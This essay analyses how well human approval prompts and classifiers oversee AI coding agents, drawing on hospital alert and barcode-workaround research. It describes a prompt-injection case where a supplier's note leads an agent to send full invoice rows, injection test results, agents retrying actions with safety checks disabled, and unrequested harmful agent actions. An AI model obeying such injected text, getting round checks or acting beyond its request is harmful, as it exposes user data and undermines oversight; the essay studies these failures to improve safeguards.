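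*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Training courses and warnings will therefore probably not fix inattentive approval.

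### What Anthropic changed

After making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. It also made a quick "yes" insufficient for some actions. For example, the classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, whatever the user has said. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, and this extra step interrupts any habit of clicking through.

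Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. An engineer checking a database she runs has more to lose than a paid tester, and she knows things about it that the classifier doesn't. Her review may be useful despite the human detection rate of 13.6%, but how much she would catch is unknown.

### Why a narrower gate can catch more

A designer who wants people to stay alert has to leave some actions out of their review. The share of dangerous actions that a person catches is

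share caught = share of dangerous actions she is asked about × share of those she detects

Suppose a narrow gate requires approval for only the riskiest kinds of action, which include 70% of the dangerous ones, and the user sees few enough prompts that she detects 17% of the dangerous actions she is asked to approve. With a broad gate that requires approval for every action, she detects 5%.

| Gate | Dangerous actions covered | Detected when asked | Caught overall |
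|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 70% | 17% | About 12% |
| Broad | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Broad, if attention never falls | 100% | 17% | 17% |

The narrow gate catches more than twice as many, although 30% of the dangerous actions never pass through it. At these detection rates, it would still catch more as long as it covered more than about 29% of them (5 ÷ 17).

The last row matters because part of the decline in Anthropic's data may come from comparing different people. If users of the broad gate detect 12%, the two gates are about equal, and if they detect more, the broad gate is better. In either case, the broad gate would still take far more of their time.

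Even 12% is a poor result, since 88 of every 100 dangerous actions would go ahead. The calculation supports both choosing a person's prompts carefully and having other checks besides her.

### Fewer prompts, or better ones

In experiments, showing people fewer prompts to keep them attentive has had disappointing results. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a test in which Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore turned off its moderate interaction warnings and kept the severe ones. The share of drug orders that produced any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings didn't change and acceptance of allergy warnings fell slightly, although the hospital had hoped that doctors would pay more attention to these other warnings.

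Even the small improvement may not mean that doctors paid more attention. Among orders with a single warning, acceptance of interaction warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Removing the moderate warnings would have produced this rise if doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and about 1.5% of moderate ones. If the removed warnings were useless, the change was still worthwhile because it spared staff about 23,000 interrupted orders in five months.

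Yan's experiment with agents had a similar result. For one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw all 18 actions.

Another group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They received about 11 prompts each but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected already, though Yan didn't test this. They reported feeling no less in control than the other groups.

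Participants in Yan's experiment each saw at most 18 prompts, so the experiment can't show what happens when a developer cuts hundreds of prompts to a handful. But it suggests that having few prompts isn't enough to make people careful.

At one hospital, the response to warnings improved as their number rose. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai where software checks every outpatient prescription. In April 2024, pharmacists corrected the dosing rule for a nasal spray used by children. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions for the spray each month, and in May it flagged about 3,000. Yet the hospital stopped 40% of all flagged prescriptions that month, up from 22% in March. The new warnings concerned a specific dose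 that a doctor could easily correct, and over the year the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for it. The overall rate had fallen to 33% by December.

So the number of prompts probably matters less than the share worth reading. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as responding has proved useful. Under the earlier assumptions, about one in six of the actions that Anthropic's classifier stops is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. A user who had to approve only the stopped actions would therefore have a good reason to read each prompt, but she would never see the dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

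Removing repeated approval requests is another easy improvement. If the user has just refused to let an agent delete a particular branch, the gate can block an identical request without prompting her again.

### Warnings in tiers

Many hospitals grade their warnings so that the serious ones stand out. But at Johns Hopkins Bayview, every warning about an order appeared in the same window, font and colour, and one order could produce 18 of them.

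The most striking evidence for tiers is Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them. The 100% rate is suspicious because greater attention would be unlikely to produce it, but a hospital would get it if doctors had no way to override the warnings.

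The Shanghai hospital's three levels show how much depends on what a warning lets the doctor do.

| Level | What the doctor has to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The levels also covered different problems, some of which are easier to fix than others. The hospital stopped 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those flagged for an inappropriate use of the drug. The table therefore can't show how much doctors would respond to the levels if the problems were the same, or whether a red box gets more attention than a grey one.

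For an agent, this suggests keeping the top tier of alerts very small and letting those alerts stop the action. Reminders that require no response belong in a log that the user can read later, because a reminder takes up her attention even if hardly anyone acts on it.

In the Shanghai system, when a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, an online pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the system approved it automatically. The pharmacist ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 cases, or about one in five. Developers shouldn't copy this feature for serious actions. If the user is away, an agent should wait for an answer or work on another part of the task.

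### Showing what an action will do

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that leaves out important facts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common prompts, which show one raw command on a single line, also give the least information. Some commands, like "make clean" in the earlier example, don't show their effects at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that 31 of 290 reports of agent incidents involved a prompt that gave the user too little information to judge it.

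Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when the approval prompt contains more information. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

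The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
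| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The user still had to notice that this broke her instruction. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Most of the benefit came from adding the facts, and a smaller part may have come from arranging them.

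Stating the effect didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the two most detailed prompts.

The fullest version took 17 seconds longer to read than the short description. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that is 4.7 hours of extra reading per dangerous request, and tired users would probably stop reading well before then. If a classifier has already filtered the requests so that one in six is dangerous, the extra reading is less than two minutes per dangerous request. Detailed prompts work best where there are few of them.

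### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can also describe its plan and ask for approval once. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which may well be true, but there are other explanations.

A plan gives the user more to object to than a single command does, because it shows misunderstandings and bad approaches that a single command rarely reveals. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a bad or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

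A plan also covers a whole task. If a task involves 16 prompts and the user independently rejects 3% of them, the chance that she rejects at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

She might therefore object to the same share of tasks either way. She may also reject a plan simply to ask for a revision, and people who want to see a plan probably intend to read it. Any of these could produce a large gap even if people read plans and prompts with equal care.

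Plans still have practical advantages. The user makes one decision instead of 16, while she is thinking about the task. But a plan can be as vague as the request to "clean up old branches", and the agent may later depart from it. In the survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted a pause when an agent departed from its plan, compared with 34% of other developers.

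If the plan contains exact targets, like the job numbers on Maria Reyes's list, a program can enforce it. If the program prompts the user only when the agent tries something outside the plan, she has a reason to read each prompt.

Anthropic's 39% includes rejections of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether people would catch more dangerous commands this way. The company could find out by showing some testers a dangerous command within a plan and others the same command in a single prompt.

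## Finding workarounds and testing whether the check works

A nurse can pass a barcode check without going near the patient by scanning a spare copy of the wristband's barcode taped to her cart. The computer logs a correct identity check, and the record doesn't distinguish that dose from one she gave properly.

Hospital researchers call this a workaround, an informal way of getting the work done without running the check as designed. An override is easier to see because the system lets the nurse proceed despite a warning or a failed scan, and logs it. A hospital that counts only overrides will overestimate how well its check works.

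### Fifteen ways round a scanner

Koppel and colleagues studied scanning at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on hospital meetings, helped one hospital list the ways its process could fail, and analysed a month of override logs from the other four. They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, they recorded a dose as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed a step or added one.

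The copied wristband is the best-known workaround. Nurses fixed copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorjambs, supply cupboards and clipboards, and some wore several patients' codes on a belt ring. If a nurse scans the wrong code from her belt, the drug matches the order, but the order is for a patient in another room. The practice saved time, and faulty equipment was much of the reason scanning took so long. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands until the scanner couldn't read them, and some of the computer carts didn't fit through the door.

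In another workaround, a nurse who needs four 50 mg tablets scans one package four times. The computer records four correct tablets, though one of the other packages may hold a different strength or a similar-looking drug. Nurses do this because the pharmacy sends several small packages for one dose, sometimes with torn or smudged barcodes. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them.

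In the third example, the check correctly fails, but the nurse doesn't see the alarm. She has left the cart in the corridor and taken the scanner into the room, where she scans the wrong patient's wristband. The alarm appears on the cart. Staff left carts in corridors because they were bulky or had to stay plugged in. Staff had learned not to trust the batteries and charged them constantly, which wore them out faster.

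Koppel and colleagues traced the 15 workarounds to 31 types of cause and found none of them malicious. Some workarounds were reasonable, such as giving an urgent drug without looking for a working scanner. They argue that repeating the rules won't help much, and that following a procedure should nearly always be easier than getting round it.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?* (2021) describes the first nurse its author watched using a new scanning system. The label on the drug was smudged, so she copied the label from the ordering system, and the scanner compared the order with itself rather than with the drug.

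### What the override logs showed

In one month, nurses at the four hospitals recorded 307,698 doses and overrode the drug scan for 31,772 of them, or 10.3%. They overrode the patient scan 4.2% of the time. For more than three quarters of the drug overrides, the only explanation was that the barcode wouldn't scan.

Most of the patients behind the 10.3% probably got the right drug, so it is not an error rate. It isn't a count of workarounds either. Of the 15 types of workaround that Koppel and colleagues list, the logs gave evidence of only three, while direct observation gave evidence of 13. The logs record the scan of a copied wristband, or four scans of the same package, as successes.

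The scanners were still worth having. Over a later year, staff at these hospitals apparently switched to a different drug or patient after 23,828 mismatch alerts. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 32,000 drug overrides in the month of logs.

### Whether workarounds lead to errors

The best-known study of whether workarounds are linked to errors is *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018). Trained observers watched nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses used workarounds for 66% of the doses. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high with a workaround as without one (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

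Omissions made up 78% of the errors, and a scan would seldom have prevented them, so we can't conclude that skipping the scan tripled the errors. A nurse in a hurry may both skip scans and forget doses. If a drug is missing from the cart, she can't scan or give it, and an observer might count this as both a workaround and an error. Only 14% of the errors were unordered drugs or wrong doses, which a scan is meant to catch, and an odds ratio for those alone would be much more informative.

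Results from the Dutch hospital that introduced single-dose packs and scanners together provide some evidence that scanning itself reduces errors. Jessurun and colleagues found errors in 13.0% of the doses that nurses scanned and 19.5% of those they didn't, and all the potentially harmful errors were in unscanned doses. Before the change, the error rate for all doses was also 19.5%. If scanning did nothing and careful nurses simply scanned more often, the unscanned doses should have had a higher error rate than that. They didn't, though the new packs may account for part of the improvement.

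In a follow-up to the four-hospital study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) examined when nurses use workarounds. They used the same 5,793 doses but reported workarounds in 62.7% of them, and did not explain the difference from the earlier 66%.

| | Doses with a workaround | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
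|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 patients per nurse | 45% (1,412 of 3,167) | Comparison group |
| 6 or more patients per nurse | 85% (2,221 of 2,626) | 5.61 (2.90–10.83) |
| Morning round | 54% (1,775 of 3,284) | Comparison group |
| Evening round | 94% (1,226 of 1,307) | 3.60 (2.11–6.14) |
| Less than two years' experience | 60% (541 of 896) | Comparison group |
| Two years' experience or more | 63% (3,069 of 4,849) | 1.03 (0.60–1.76) |

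Workload seems to have a large effect and experience almost none, so extra training for new nurses probably wouldn't fix the problem. But each of the four hospitals had its own scanning software, and nurses averaged six or seven patients at two of them and four or five at the other two. Part of the apparent effect of workload could therefore come from clumsier software at the busier hospitals.

The finding that workarounds were more common on some days than on quiet Sundays is shakier. Sunday had the highest raw share of any day, at 70%, and fell below those other days only after adjustment.

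### A death after an override

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was due to have the sedative Versed. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into a computerised drug cabinet, but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override that gave access to a much larger stock of drugs and typed "VE" again. This search brought up vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Vaught injected it by mistake, and Murphey died.

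Vaught told the state nursing board that Vanderbilt's nurses overrode the cabinets every day and couldn't get a bag of fluids otherwise. The hospital has never confirmed or denied this. Another former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, testified that the cabinets were causing delays at the time and that nurses could use overrides to avoid the delays.

Prosecutors treated the override as reckless, and the trial ended in a guilty verdict. Whether the override was unusual depends on how many nurses made on an ordinary day. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, points out that the federal report on the death doesn't discuss that number. If Vaught's account is right, overrides had stopped working as a warning long before that day, and another one in the log would have alerted nobody.

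ECRI's *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict* blames several faults in the system, including a cabinet that released a paralysing drug after two typed letters and couldn't search brand and generic names together. "Versed" and "vecuronium" share only their first two letters. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, reports that ISMP officials want cabinets to require five letters.

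### Standing permissions and disabled checks

Claude Code users can bypass its permission prompts in similar ways. They can write standing permissions, which let certain commands run without a prompt, or turn off permission checks for a whole session. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

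Most of these permissions are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow something nearly equivalent, such as any Python program. Both figures seem to be shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do practically anything.

A user with such a rule gets no prompts for those commands, so her approval record may look careful. Her reason for writing the rule is also much like a nurse's reason for taping a barcode to a cart. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts, which was pushing them towards bypassing the checks entirely. A sandbox would be safer than bypassing the checks, but Anthropic concedes that it takes work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability.

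Agents too have retried an action with a safety check disabled.

Using a check in more sessions can catch more bad actions than improving the check itself. Suppose a check catches 83% of bad actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in its test on real overeager actions, but a quarter of all bad actions happen in sessions without it. It then catches 62% overall. Raising its detection rate to 90% would increase that to about 68%. Turning on the existing check in half of the unchecked sessions would increase it to about 73%, if those sessions are typical.

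These figures predate August, when auto mode became the default on most subscription plans. A designer who makes a similar change should measure whether people then stop turning the checks off.

### Comparing the logs with another record

An audit usually starts with the logs, because they already exist and cover every day. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* analysed 613,868 doses on five wards of a London hospital group over the first 16 months of scanning. Nurses scanned 67% of drugs on one ward and 5.6% on another. Scanning declined on four of the five wards. On the fifth, where a senior nurse ran a campaign to promote scanning, drug scanning rose from under 20% to over 55%.

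The reasons that nurses gave for not scanning are less reliable. On four of the wards, the most common reason was "barcode unreadable", which was also the first item on the menu. Observers saw staff on busy wards skip the prompt without trying to scan. A hospital could test whether the answers reflect the real reasons by changing the order of the menu. If "scanner not available" moved to the top and became the most common answer, that would suggest staff were picking the first item, and the answers would not justify spending money on better labels.

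Logs can also show when a warning is poor. In one month on four of the wards, 37% of mismatch alerts led the nurse to change what she was doing. The figure was 82% for a wrong wristband and 27% for a discontinued or expired order. Some alerts were wrong, such as when a nurse used two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose.

A log can't show which actions bypassed the check or fooled it. To find the ones that bypassed it, an organization can compare the log with a record that the check doesn't produce. Hospitals already do this when they count their stock of controlled drugs. The cluster where Maria Reyes's agent deletes old jobs could keep its own record of every deletion. Suppose that record lists 1,000 deletions by agents in a month, and the gate's log lists 800. The other 200 bypassed the gate. Standing permissions might explain 150 of them, and somebody should investigate the remaining 50.

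The number of blocks in a log is also easy to misread, because it can include harmless actions blocked by mistake. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions and takes this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto could therefore see that figure even if its agents never tried anything dangerous. To find out whether they did, someone has to read a sample of the blocked actions and judge whether each was dangerous.

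### Watching people work

Observation finds problems that the logs record as successes. In Sydney, observers found that only 1% of mandatory double checks were independent. Observers can also learn the causes if they ask staff why they did something a particular way and staff don't expect to be punished for the answer.

People may behave better while someone watches. Patient Safety Solutions summarises a Norwegian study in which nurses failed to scan 29% of drugs and 20% of wristbands. One nurse admitted that she was using the scanner during the study but didn't use it regularly otherwise, so the failure rates were probably higher outside the study. The Dutch researchers tried to limit this effect by telling nurses that they were being observed but not exactly what was being recorded.

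Observation is also a poor way to find rare disasters. The Dutch observers had agreed to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, but in 5,793 doses they never had to. Observers who compare practice with local rules will miss bad practices that the rules now allow. Koppel and colleagues suspect they missed some workarounds because these had become accepted as "best practices".

With agents, a reviewer can read the full record of a session afterwards instead of watching in person. The record shows what the agent did and what the user approved, but not whether the user read the prompt. The time between the prompt and the click can help the reviewer judge that. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds on even the shortest prompt, so a user who approves a deletion in one second probably hasn't thought about it.

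### Planting errors

An auditor who plants errors, as in the nursing simulations and Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, knows the right answer in advance, which solves the main problem with logs and observation.

Developers can use planted errors to improve a check as well as to measure it, provided some are held back for testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that Anthropic's classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

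If a check misses 120 of 1,000 attacks (12%), the changed version would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 the old version caught. That 2% loss is a good reason to rerun old tests after every change.

A planted error also has to reach the check to test it. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But even with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models ignored nearly all the attacks without permission checks, the test shows very little about auto mode's check.

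The same evaluation is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access removes.

The main limitation of planted errors is that they test only the mistakes the auditor thought of. A team that plants only obviously destructive commands won't learn whether its agent would delete the wrong job when the command looks plausible. Real incidents are the best source of new tests, including requests like "cancel my job" that look harmless but can lead an agent to cancel someone else's job.

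### How many tests are enough

Small tests give very imprecise miss rates. The range of about 9% to 30% given earlier for Anthropic's classifier comes from about nine misses in 52 real overeager actions. A true miss rate *p* is consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, if

|9/52 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

The right side is the largest gap that chance would normally produce. Solving for *p* gives a range from 9.4% to 29.7%, so the classifier might let through anywhere from about one in 11 overeager actions to about three in 10. The table shows how the range narrows if a larger test has the same share of misses.

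| Bad actions tested | Missed | Range for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 9% to 30% |
| 208 | 36 | 13% to 23% |
| 520 | 90 | 14% to 21% |

Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the width of the range. Comparing two versions of a check takes even more cases. A developer who tests each version on different bad actions would need about 370 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the miss rate from 17% to 10%. Testing both versions on the same actions usually takes fewer.

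A perfect score can be misleading too. If a team plants 20 errors and the check catches all of them, the true miss rate could still be 14%, because a check with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, no successes in 720 independent attacks would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs used only 72 different attacks. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the test is closer to 72 attempts than 720, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to about 4%.

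Anthropic says its set of real overeager actions is small because an agent has to try something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. Artificial cases are much easier to produce in large numbers but may not resemble what agents do. A developer needs both, and should report the results separately so that good results on a thousand easy artificial cases don't hide poor results on 50 real ones.

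### Reviewing the harm that got through

The remaining method is to work backwards from what went wrong. It covers real consequences, but only those that somebody recognises and records correctly. Vanderbilt told the local medical examiner that Murphey had died of "natural" causes, according to KFF Health News, and the error came out months later through an anonymous tip. Until then, a review of deaths from drug errors would have missed hers.

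The closest equivalent for agents is Anthropic's review of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, drawn from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The review found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Here is an invented example in which both modes are equally dangerous and the systems flag every harmful session.

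| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made the safety systems more likely to flag a session. Nothing suggests they work this way, and a different bias could make auto mode look worse than it is. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell without knowing how many sessions ran in each mode and what share were flagged.

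Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Even in manual mode, they may not have reviewed many commands, since about half of command-line users had standing permissions for shell commands. The comparison is therefore between auto mode and manual mode as people use it. This is reasonable for a company choosing a default, but it is weaker evidence of how auto mode compares with a person who reads every prompt.

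A model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for each action, and it may share the classifier's typical mistake of treating a vague request as permission. If it does, the 2.4% would leave out harms that followed vague requests, and the review would miss the cases that auto mode handles worst.

A randomised comparison would avoid most of these difficulties. Anthropic could randomly assign half of a group of willing users to each mode and have people who don't know the mode grade a random sample of all their sessions. Reliably detecting the difference implied by Anthropic's percentages would take about 4,500 graded sessions in each group. This assumes that one session in ten is flagged in either mode and that unflagged sessions are harmless, which would put serious harm at 0.63% and 0.24% of all sessions.
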